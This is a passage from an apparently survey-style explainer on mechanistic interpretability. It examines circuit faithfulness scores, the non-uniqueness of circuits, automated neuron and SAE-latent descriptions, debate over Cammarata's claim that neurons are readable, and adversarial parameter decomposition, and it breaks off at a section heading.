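There is evidence of more than one mechanism even within the original IOI templates. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, these circuits fell into two groups, depending on whether the indirect object came before or after the subject in the first part of the sentence. When the indirect object came second, four heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and a name mover used this mark to find it. When it came first, the model relied on more general signs of parallel structure. Both groups shared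 the name-copying step, but its input came from different sources. Miller and colleagues had also found a higher faithfulness score when the indirect object came second.

Faithfulness scores do not show whether a circuit is one mechanism or a mixture of several. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found one circuit for addition and another for recalling which object is in which box. Neither worked on the other task, scoring −0.17 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 matches the full model. A single circuit found from a mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. About 98% of its connections were also in one or both of those circuits.

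### When faithfulness prefers a worse circuit

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the score ranks them correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made many same-sized variants of published circuits by replacing some of their parts. They measured faithfulness by how closely each variant's probabilities matched the full model's. On separate prompts, they measured how often the variant's answers agreed with the full model's or, on the greater-than task, how often it gave a valid year. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the more faithful one did worse on this second measure.

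| Task in GPT-2 small | Activations from another prompt | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |

With zero ablation, faithfulness scores were no better than chance at identifying the better of two greater-than circuits. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score gave valid years 25.5 percentage points less often than the other. Geng and colleagues compared circuits from four automatic search methods on four tasks, using activations from another prompt for the ablation, and found that faithfulness misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs.

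The researchers argue that ablation sends unusual inputs to the remaining parts of the model, and that some circuits perform better on these inputs than others without being better accounts of the intact model. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 misrankings. This supports the explanation, but the researchers had selected those 100 cases because the misranking was persistent.

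The second measure is also an imperfect guide to the true mechanism. It too requires ablation, and it compares only answers, whereas faithfulness compares whole distributions. A circuit can shift the probabilities considerably without changing the answer, or change the answer with a tiny shift. The published IOI circuit agreed with the full model on 99% of the test prompts, even though it recovers only 87% of the logit difference by the original measure.

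### Counting every set of heads

Wang and colleagues could not test every subset of their 26 heads for completeness, because there are about 67 million of them. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, made an exhaustive search possible by limiting it to the 14 most influential heads in GPT-2 small. They tested all 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 pairs of IOI prompts. The two prompts in a pair repeated different names and so had different answers. For each subset, they replaced the heads' outputs at the last token with those from the other prompt. They counted a subset as sufficient if the model then preferred the other prompt's answer more than 90% of the time.

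The smallest sufficient set had three heads in GPT-2 small and two in each of five other models with the same architecture. All six models were 98.9% to 99.8% accurate on the task. The result shows how many heads carry the answer at the end. It does not reduce the IOI circuit from 26 heads to three, because the outputs copied from the other prompt already included what the earlier heads had computed.

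Pythia provides a cleaner comparison, because ten training runs of Pythia-160M differ only in their random seed. All ten were 91% to 99% accurate on IOI, but the number of heads the answer depended on varied. It depended on one head in two runs, two heads in four runs, and three heads in three runs. In the remaining run, the smallest set the search found had five heads. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one run and 23.6% in another.

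The circuit can also change during training while accuracy stays nearly constant. In the run that He and colleagues followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% after step 20,000. Over the same period, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, and the size of the smallest set found changed 12 times. A published circuit may therefore describe only one checkpoint of one training run.

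Small samples also cause errors. When He and colleagues estimated success rates on 100 prompts, they wrongly accepted 38% of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16%. Testing many sets on the same prompts makes it likely that one will pass by luck. When the researchers instead kept testing until the evidence reached a fixed standard, they wrongly accepted none of these claims in 3,600 trials on the six models.

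### Why several circuits can fit

Some disagreement between circuits may be unavoidable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network receives an input X that is 0 or 1, copies it to two nodes A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A or only B reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't decide between them, because they are the same size. But if researchers set B to 1 when X is 0, the full network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0. With enough interventions on single nodes, only the circuit containing both A and B always matches the full network.

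*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studied trained networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be enumerated. Several circuits reproduced the behaviour with no error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Larger models have so many possible circuits that some are likely to match the behaviour by coincidence. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, very different sets of connections can add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a wide enough margin, the small difference does not change the prediction. The proof does not show that the intact model uses these alternative circuits.

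Real models may be less ambiguous when their confidence is high. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### What would answer these objections?

Different circuits would matter much less if they were versions of one mechanism, and there is some evidence that they are. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters through training. The heads that filled particular roles changed, but the overall algorithm stayed the same and often appeared in models of other sizes. This suggests that a description of the algorithm stays accurate for longer than a list of the heads that carry it out at one checkpoint.

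*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for structure shared between models without matching individual heads. In each of six models, including three sizes of GPT-2, it identified a small set of directions that control the IOI answer. After removing the effects of the task variables and the sentence template, the strongest correlations between models averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52, compared with 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23 when the prompts were shuffled. The models therefore share some, but far from all, of their internal variation on this task.

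Researchers can also test directly whether one circuit can replace another. In Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that changing the input text while keeping the task fixed produced circuits that had different structures but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead changed the analysis in ways that researchers could reasonably defend, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Both results could be right, so neither settles the question for circuits in general.

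A stronger answer would be a circuit that works on new prompts and in new models, and that lets researchers predict the results of experiments. The closest example is in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026), which studies three base models with three to four billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B). Each prompt gives the model several sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant events and "bar" for unpleasant ones, and the model has to label a new sentence.

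In Gao and Gao's account of Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads in the middle layers write each example's class onto the label that follows it. About 90 later heads compare the new sentence's class with these records and copy the matching label. Another signal allows this step only if some label has appeared more than once. About two dozen other heads lower the score of the most recent label, which would otherwise score too high.

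The circuit does well on several tests where other circuits do poorly. The same steps appear in all three models, although different heads perform them. In Qwen3-4B, the examples favoured the correct label by 2.9 nats when the labels were meaningful words. A set of 189 heads, together with certain late MLP layers, kept about 2.7 of those nats, while a random set of the same size kept none. Gao and Gao also built a small working transformer from the design by hand, and a small transformer they trained from scratch developed the same parts.

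The account covers only choosing between two labels with up to 12 examples, not longer tasks or instructions. A formula for the heads' attention predicted results with fewer examples but failed with 18. When the labels are meaningful words, the model's preference for a word because of its meaning comes from outside the circuit. Some predictions Gao and Gao wrote down in advance also failed. For example, they expected to find at most ten further important heads in the last layers and found 37. With rare words as labels, an earlier version of the circuit favoured the correct label by 0.96 nats more than the full model, whose margin was 1.57. That version therefore outperformed the model, as the IOI circuit did, and is not an exact account of it.

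### From selected tasks to ordinary text

Even perfect circuits for all the tasks above would leave most of GPT-2 small's behaviour unexplained. Khadka tested a circuit-finding program on IOI, greater-than and six other tasks for which researchers have published GPT-2 small circuits, including subject-verb agreement, acronyms and simple logic puzzles. This is not a complete list, but it shows how specific these tasks are. Khadka found no published sparse circuit for recalling capital cities.

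Automatic methods could quickly add to the list of known circuits. Khadka's program found a circuit for capital cities that uses 650 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections and has a faithfulness of 0.89. But the program only finds the connections, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

The scores of separate circuits cannot be added together. One score is a share of a logit difference, another is a share of a probability difference, and each depends on the ablation and sentences used to measure it. Circuits also share heads and MLP layers. Most importantly, the scores do not measure how often a task comes up in ordinary text.

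A rough calculation suggests that a perfect IOI circuit would explain very little of GPT-2 small's total loss, which is about 3.03 nats per token on web text. Suppose that one token in 10,000 (an invented frequency) requires a choice between two names like the one in IOI. The loss on that choice would be ln 2, or 0.69 nats, if the model gave both names equal probability, and about 0.03 nats if it favoured the correct name by 35 to 1. The circuit would then explain an improvement of about 0.66 nats on each of those tokens, which is less than 0.0001 nats averaged over all text. A thousand equally rare tasks with similar improvements would together explain less than 0.1 nats.

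To find out how much of the whole model a collection of circuits explains, researchers would have to run the circuits together on ordinary text, ablate everything else and measure the loss. They would also need a rule for which circuits apply at each token. No published collection of task circuits for GPT-2 small includes such a test. The copy-suppression study uses ordinary text, but it describes one of the model's 144 heads, and removing that head raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

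## How many neurons, attention heads and features still lack a good description?

Nobody has a reliable count of how many neurons, attention heads and features in GPT-2 or Pythia lack a good description, and published figures for language models vary widely. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Only 1.7% of the neurons got descriptions that did well on the most generous test. In 2026, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire estimated that about 2% to 4% of a newer model's neurons were still not understood. These figures use different models and standards, so they do not show that anyone now understands GPT-2 better.

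### How to score a description

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons, far too many for people to study one by one. Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI automated the work in their 2023 paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Their method, known as automated interpretability, has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, with the activation marked on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
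2. GPT-4 then gets only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations. The score is the correlation between the two.

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron's activation, and a score of 0 means the description doesn't help predict it. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in activation that the predictions explain, so a score of 0.7 leaves about half unexplained.

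A low score can have several causes. The neuron may do several unrelated things, or those things may have something in common that GPT-4 missed. The description may also be correct but hard to apply token by token.

The score also depends heavily on the test text. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on the names of volcanoes, 3 on loosely related words such as "heat" and "mountain", and 0 on everything else. GPT-4 describes it as responding to the names of volcanoes and predicts activity only on those names.

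| Test text | Volcano names | Related words | Other tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens of ordinary text | 1 | 100 | 899 | 0.32 |
| 100 tokens, chosen to include strong activations | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.96 |

Both rows show the same neuron and description. The description predicts the strong activations but misses the weak ones, which make up most of the neuron's activity in ordinary text. Whether this neuron counts as explained depends on how much the weak activations affect the model's output, which the score does not measure.

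Later studies often use a simpler test called detection. A model uses the description to predict whether the neuron or latent will be active anywhere in a passage, but not how strongly or on which token.

### Early surveys of neurons and heads

Bills and colleagues scored GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. The descriptions of 1.7% of neurons scored above 0.7 on a mixture of random passages and passages that strongly activated the neuron, but only about 0.2% did on random passages alone. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October 2026, Cammarata recalls the 1.7% as the project's most generous measure. Descriptions written by people also scored poorly, so GPT-4's writing was not the only obstacle.

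Reading neurons by hand had given a similar impression. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in their one-layer model on a 14-point scale, the median neuron scored 0, which, according to Cammarata, meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for "universal" neurons, which reappear when the same model is trained again from a different random start. Such neurons seemed more likely to have a clear meaning. The researchers compared neurons across five training runs of each model, using 100 million tokens of text, and found that only 1% to 5% were universal. Most of those had clear interpretations, such as the first letter of a word or the position in the text. But a neuron that appears in only one run may still be easy to describe, so these percentages don't measure how many neurons have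 a good description.

An attention head is harder to summarize than a neuron because it outputs a vector (64 numbers in GPT-2 small), while a neuron outputs one number. Connor Kissane and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by training sparse autoencoders on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention layers. For each of the 144 heads, they examined the ten latents to which that head contributed most. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads had several unrelated roles, which would leave at most 14 heads with a single role.

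More roles might turn up among the unexamined latents, but roles that look unrelated may also have something in common that nobody has noticed. For example, head L10H7 seemed to hurt the model's performance on the IOI task until McDougall and colleagues found that it suppresses copying in general. The 90% figure also doesn't measure the share of heads that lack a description, because a head with three roles is well described if someone has listed all three.

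### SAE latents

Researchers adopted SAEs partly because they expected latents to be easier to describe than neurons. Cunningham and colleagues found that their Pythia latents scored higher on average. But there is no agreed figure for the share of GPT-2 or Pythia latents with poor descriptions. Studies often report only averages, and they use different tests.

Any such share would also depend on the score a description needs to count as good. All five example latents that Cunningham and colleagues published fail if the cutoff is 0.7, but most pass if the description only has to do better than chance. Five latents are also too few to estimate the share.

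Scores can also rise without the SAE capturing more of the model. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of choosing a small set of activations to train on: picking them at random, or picking ones that are as far apart as possible, which favours unusually large activations. In Gemma 2 2B, the second method chose activations that were 19% to 29% larger than average. Latents from its SAEs got better description scores in 79% of comparisons across three models, including Pythia-160M. But when researchers replaced the model's activations with these SAEs' reconstructions, its predictions generally worsened more than with random selection.

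### Good descriptions of a random network

A high automated score may not mean that a latent corresponds to something the model has learned. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers. Latents from the random copies, which had learned nothing, got scores similar to those of latents from the trained models.

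This is because text has plenty of structure before any model processes it. Even a random network produces different activations for different tokens, so an SAE can learn a latent that is active on the word "Paris" whether the network is trained or random. "The word Paris" accurately describes both latents, although the random network has learned nothing about Paris.

However, Heap and colleagues found that latents in the random copies mostly responded to particular tokens, while those in the trained models tended to respond to a wider variety, as a latent for an abstract concept would. The result therefore does not show that the trained models' latents are meaningless, but a high score is weak evidence that a latent reflects something learned unless latents from a random copy score clearly lower on the same test.

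### Different latents from the same model

Two SAEs trained on the same model often learn different latents, which suggests that an SAE's dictionary is not a list of the model's own features. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose compared SAEs that differed only in their random initialization. For one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,072 had a match in another run. Delisle and Tan found a similar result in GPT-2 small, where almost none of the 50 most important latents reappeared.

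*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* varies the amount of training data instead of the random start. The researchers trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They paired the latents of the two SAEs twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, maximizing total similarity each time. They counted a latent as having a counterpart if its partner was the same in both pairings, and as shared if the cosine similarity was also above 0.7 for both directions.

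These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| Type of SAE | Training tokens | Have a counterpart | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The researchers report a similar pattern in Pythia-160M. A latent and its counterpart may have unrelated meanings if they are not closely aligned. In one moderately aligned pair, one latent's description was about medical topics, particularly cancer, while its partner's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both descriptions were about comparative words, such as those before "than".

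Description scores did not show this. In one ReLU configuration for Gemma 2 2B, the average score rose only from 0.703 with 5 million training tokens to 0.712 with 500 million.

More training data may never lead different SAEs to learn all the same latents. The paper includes a proof that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same latents under certain conditions, one of which is that only one best dictionary exists, apart from the order of its entries. If several dictionaries are equally good, two SAEs can each reach a best solution and still learn different latents.

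On a less pessimistic reading, the SAEs may have found the same space each time and chosen different axes for it, much as a map can use north and east or north-east and north-west. The same paper cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues from 2026, in which the latents that changed between runs contributed little to the reconstruction or to predictions, and fell within the same small regions of the activation space each time. Delisle and Tan's result for GPT-2 small seems to conflict with this, because removing the latents that failed to reappear did the most damage. But they attribute part of that damage to breaking up pairs of latents that cancel each other, so those latents may look more important than they are.

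A count of undescribed latents applies to one particular SAE. Counting neurons avoids this problem because they are parts of the model itself, so everyone who studies GPT-2 small has the same 36,864 of them.

### Were neurons readable all along?

Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argues in an essay that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis. It dates from 15 October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

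Much of the argument concerns InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network that supplied some of the best-known examples of polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had seemed interpretable. When Cammarata retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

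Cammarata also trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for the narrower categories. Superposition predicts instead that a network short of space will pack unrelated things together. This is a relevant test, but Cammarata's conclusion relies on judging which things are related, and image networks may differ from language models.

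For language models, Cammarata proposes that a neuron that seems to have several unrelated functions usually started with one and expanded from it. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it polysemantic, but its training history shows how these functions are connected.

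The figures that drew most attention come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters. They count "poles" rather than neurons. In Qwen models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that it computes from the residual stream, so it can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each side is one pole. Cammarata's estimates are:

- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
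- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Each percentage depends on what the auditors choose to count. Including weaker activations makes a neuron look broader. For example, one neuron responds most strongly to the Titanic, and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Auditors also have to decide whether similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Some apparent extra jobs were errors, because the auditing tool used only the text before a token. Its results therefore didn't show that the Titanic neuron was also active when the next word was going to be "boat". In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. Cammarata doubts that a single score is very important, and included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

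The 90% figure is far higher than 1.7%, but the two studies differ in too many ways to say why. A neuron in GPT-2 XL passed the 2023 test only if a short description closely predicted its activations, token by token. A pole in Qwen3-32B counts toward the 90% if its activity seems to have one main theme. The invented volcano neuron would easily pass the Qwen3-32B test but would fail the 2023 test on ordinary text.

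Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately also helps. A neuron that does one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative counts as two clean poles, though someone describing the whole neuron would call it polysemantic. This makes little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia neurons, because their activations never fall below about −0.17.

Cammarata credits both better tools and more modern models for the improvement. If changes in architecture made InceptionV1's neurons cleaner, then GPT-2's neurons, which have an older design, could be as messy as they seemed in 2023. Neither of Goodfire's studies re-examined GPT-2 or Pythia. Running the new tools on GPT-2 XL would take little compute by current standards and would help separate the effect of better tools from that of cleaner neurons.

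### Three tests on a newer model

On 10 November 2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported some of the measurements that the essay lacked, from experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model. Each MLP layer in an MoE model consists of many small MLPs, and only a few of them run on each token. Cammarata is one of the paper's five authors.

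They first tested how many activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2% of the MoE neuron activations on each run of the model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This suggests that researchers could focus on the strongest 7.8% and still cover most of what these neurons contribute. The result is compatible with *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents.

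A 2.9% rise in loss is modest, but perhaps less modest than it sounds. Under the power law that converts loss into training compute, the ablated model would match one trained with 56% of the compute if β is 0.05, or 75% if β is 0.1. These are the same invented values of β used earlier.

More importantly, this experiment measures sparsity, not understanding. The remaining activations kept their exact values, whether or not anyone could describe them. The result also does not mean that researchers can ignore 92% of the neurons, because the set of weak activations changes from token to token, and a neuron that is unimportant on one token may be essential on the next.

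Tigges and colleagues next asked how many different roles a neuron has. They traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than only judging whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped its activations into "modes" by role. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for instance, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

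Grouping by role is a better test than grouping by topic, because texts on different topics can require the same computation. But grouping by role can also make neurons look simpler, since a looser definition of "the same role" leaves fewer modes.

Finally, they had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions. In one of several tests, a judge model used the descriptions to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. For a neuron that is rarely active, this test is easier than finding its passages in a large collection. Suppose a neuron is active in 1% of passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive ones. Out of 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 active ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 others, so only 16% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

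Their harder test is closer to the question of whether the description captures what the model uses. They ablated a neuron, which did some damage to the model, and then replaced its strong activations with values that another model had predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage, measured against a ceiling on how much could be restored:

share recovered = damage repaired by the simulated values / most damage that could be repaired

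The ceiling matters. If ablating a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 nats and at most 0.008 of that could be repaired, a score of 73% would mean a repair of about 0.0058 nats, or 58% of the total damage. (These numbers are invented.)

This result is still much stronger than a correlation because it depends on how the error affects the model, so a description gets little credit for predicting activity that makes no difference. But the simulation covers only strong activations, and the damage comes from ablating a single neuron. If simulated values replaced thousands of neurons at once, the errors could compound, as they do when transcoders replace every MLP layer.

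The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that they had identified what drives the strongest activations, but weaker evidence about what else the neurons respond to.

### The replies

Several researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. *Media Monitor* relays their views from a 19 October report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that did not make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. He also thought Cammarata was stretching the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group,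 wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

The November experiments partly address Potts's criticism, because they let others measure and dispute the claim about neurons. They do less to address Nanda and Hilton's objections, which concern how much anyone can learn about the model from a readable neuron.

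A later criticism concerns the text used to obtain these results. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), argues that interpretability is most valuable when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions need to stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. The post suggests testing them on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt, meaningless strings of words, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

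A neuron that seems to have one function on ordinary text could have another on these kinds of text. The agents wrote strongly activating texts that went beyond anything in the collection, which is slight evidence against this possibility. But they wrote those texts to fit the description, so the texts could not reveal a function that the description left out.

### How both 90% and 0.01% can be asserted

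The two percentages have different denominators. Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, and Hilton's 0.01% is a share of a model's inner workings. Inner workings have no standard unit, so Hilton's figure is better read as a judgement of how much remains to be done than as a measurement.

In GPT-2 small, a very high and a very low figure could describe the same state of knowledge. The model has 36,864 neurons, and someone who accurately described each one could fairly claim to have described 100% of them. But any neuron can also influence any neuron in a later layer, which gives about 623 million possible connections. If that person had also explained one connection for every neuron, they would have covered 0.006% of the connections. The 100% figure would overstate how well the model was understood, but 0.006% would understate it, because most of those connections are probably weak or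 unimportant. Hilton may have had something quite different in mind.

Both of Goodfire's main results concern neurons in MLP layers, not the attention heads that control which information moves between tokens. A description such as "active on mentions of the Titanic" identifies when a neuron is active but doesn't explain how the model recognizes the ship, or how thousands of active neurons together produce the next word.

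Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far descriptions of single neurons can be combined. Good descriptions would explain much of the model's behaviour if a few neurons with clear functions account for most of the computation on each token. But if the model relies on patterns across many neurons, its behaviour could be hard to predict even with a perfect description of every neuron. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that the importance of such combinations is still an open question.

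## Do newer ways of dividing a model leave less behind?

Newer methods explain some things that SAEs and transcoders leave out, including how attention patterns arise, but their published results do not show that the unexplained share of GPT-2 has shrunk. Some researchers divide a model's weights instead of its activations. Others have gone back to neurons, translated activations into ordinary prose, or trained new models that are easier to interpret. Each approach leaves something unexplained, and for some of them no one has published a measurement of how much.

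### Splitting up the weights

An SAE describes a model's intermediate results, but the weights are what compute them. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights into simple parts, few of which matter on any one token. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each uvᵀ is a rank-one matrix. It maps an input x to u(v·x), which is the direction u scaled by how strongly x points along the direction v. A matrix can have more of these parts than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle features in superposition. The last term, Δ, is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts.

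Requiring the parts to sum to W does little to determine what they are. For example, the two-by-two identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, is the sum of one part that keeps only the first coordinate and another that keeps only the second. It can also be split this way along any other pair of perpendicular directions.

The second and most important requirement is that, on any token, researchers should be able to remove the unneeded parts in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the model's output. Removing them all at once is a weaker test. Suppose that one part raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary. But removing only one changes the prediction, so both count as needed under the stricter test.

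The stricter test also rules out a way of cheating that Bushnaq and colleagues describe. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text and declare all the others unneeded. One extra part, never needed for any text, would make the parts add up to the original model. This decomposition would be a lookup table and would reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails when some of the supposedly unneeded parts stay switched on, because they interfere with the part meant to act alone.

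### The remainder in a four-layer model

Bushnaq and colleagues call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. It builds on two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which researchers had tried mainly on toy models. Researchers also tried to apply the stochastic version to one layer of GPT-2 small, but without testing the worst possible combinations of removals.

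VPD trains a separate network that uses the model's activations to assign each part an importance between 0 and 1 on each token. Training pushes these importances down, so that few parts count as needed. It also weakens the less important parts, either at random or in the combination that a search finds most damaging, and adjusts the parts to preserve the model's predictions.

The 67-million-parameter test model has four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 parts, of which 9,972 were still in use at the end of training. On average, the model needed 205 of them to process a token. Those 205 parts would contain fewer than 800,000 numbers even if they all came from the larger MLP matrices, compared with about 28 million in the 24 matrices.

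The leftover Δ terms have an importance of zero by definition. They can be more complicated than any single part, so training also keeps them small. Removing them caused the 0.01-nat rise in loss mentioned earlier. Also removing every part with an importance of zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 12% of its training.

Those figures come from removing everything VPD marks as unneeded. The harder test is to search for the most damaging combination of removals, adjusting them at each step to push the predictions further from the original model's.

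| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the model could still write text that made some sense. After 160, its predictions were worse than uniform guesses. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so a score of 25 means that the damaged model confidently predicted the wrong tokens. Damaging certain combinations of the parts that VPD marks as unneeded can therefore still ruin the model's predictions.

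It is unclear how much this matters. The test is meant to ensure that researchers can combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the model's behaviour on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should work on both. That could hold for every combination researchers want to use, even if a deliberate search can find exceptions. Complete robustness may also be unrealistic, because a search can add up many tiny, accidental interactions between parts that hardly affect the intact model. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition should have more.

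### Why an exact sum is not an explanation

The parts and Δ always add up to the original weights because Δ is defined as the original weights minus the parts. This would be true even if the parts were random, so an exact sum only confirms that the arithmetic is correct. The size of Δ measures how much of the weights lies outside the parts, but not how much of the model's behaviour anyone understands.

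Even when Δ is negligible, the combined effect of the parts is not the sum of their separate effects, because the model applies nonlinear functions to them. Suppose one part contributes +3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2, and the neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative inputs into 0. Together the parts produce an output of 1, but separately they would produce 3 and 0, which add up to 3. Someone who understood each part alone would still have to work out what they do together, and a typical token involves about 200 parts.

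Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study how the parts interact. They draw graphs of how strongly one part influences another on a given text, but nobody could compute the model's output from such a graph without running the model. Early results suggest that the parts interact more simply than they might have, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

The decomposition also leaves out the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and, in this model, turns the final vectors back into logits. That matrix contains about 39 million of the model's 67 million parameters. It may be easier to understand than the rest, since each row belongs to a known token.

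### VPD against transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. VPD raised the loss less at the same sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP layer or active parameters. But they had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output and the transcoders only to copy each layer's activations, which gave VPD an advantage. When they matched the training objectives, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it held up better than the transcoders when the test differed from the training objective.

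The methods differed more clearly when the researchers varied the number of parts available. Larger transcoder dictionaries contain more active latents, partly because broad latents split into narrower ones. VPD kept using 6,500 to 7,000 parts even when the number available was eight times that of the smallest run, and its sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the number of parts VPD uses reflects something about the model and not just the researchers' choice of dictionary size, though it does not guarantee that every part is correct.

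Unlike transcoders, VPD also covers attention. It splits the matrices that determine the attention patterns, while attribution graphs usually hold those patterns fixed. In one layer of the test model, a single pair of parts accounted for most of the attention to the previous token and others just before it. One head attended to these tokens most strongly, but removing the pair's contribution destroyed the behaviour in several heads. A circuit that used whole heads as its units would have split this one mechanism across those heads.

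Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing a part of the model by hand. They found one that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon, and changed it so that the model would produce a face with an "o" for a mouth. The edit worked, but it had more side effects on other text than a small conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples. They chose this task because the model seemed to have only a few parts for it, so other behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

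### Splitting up GPT-2 small

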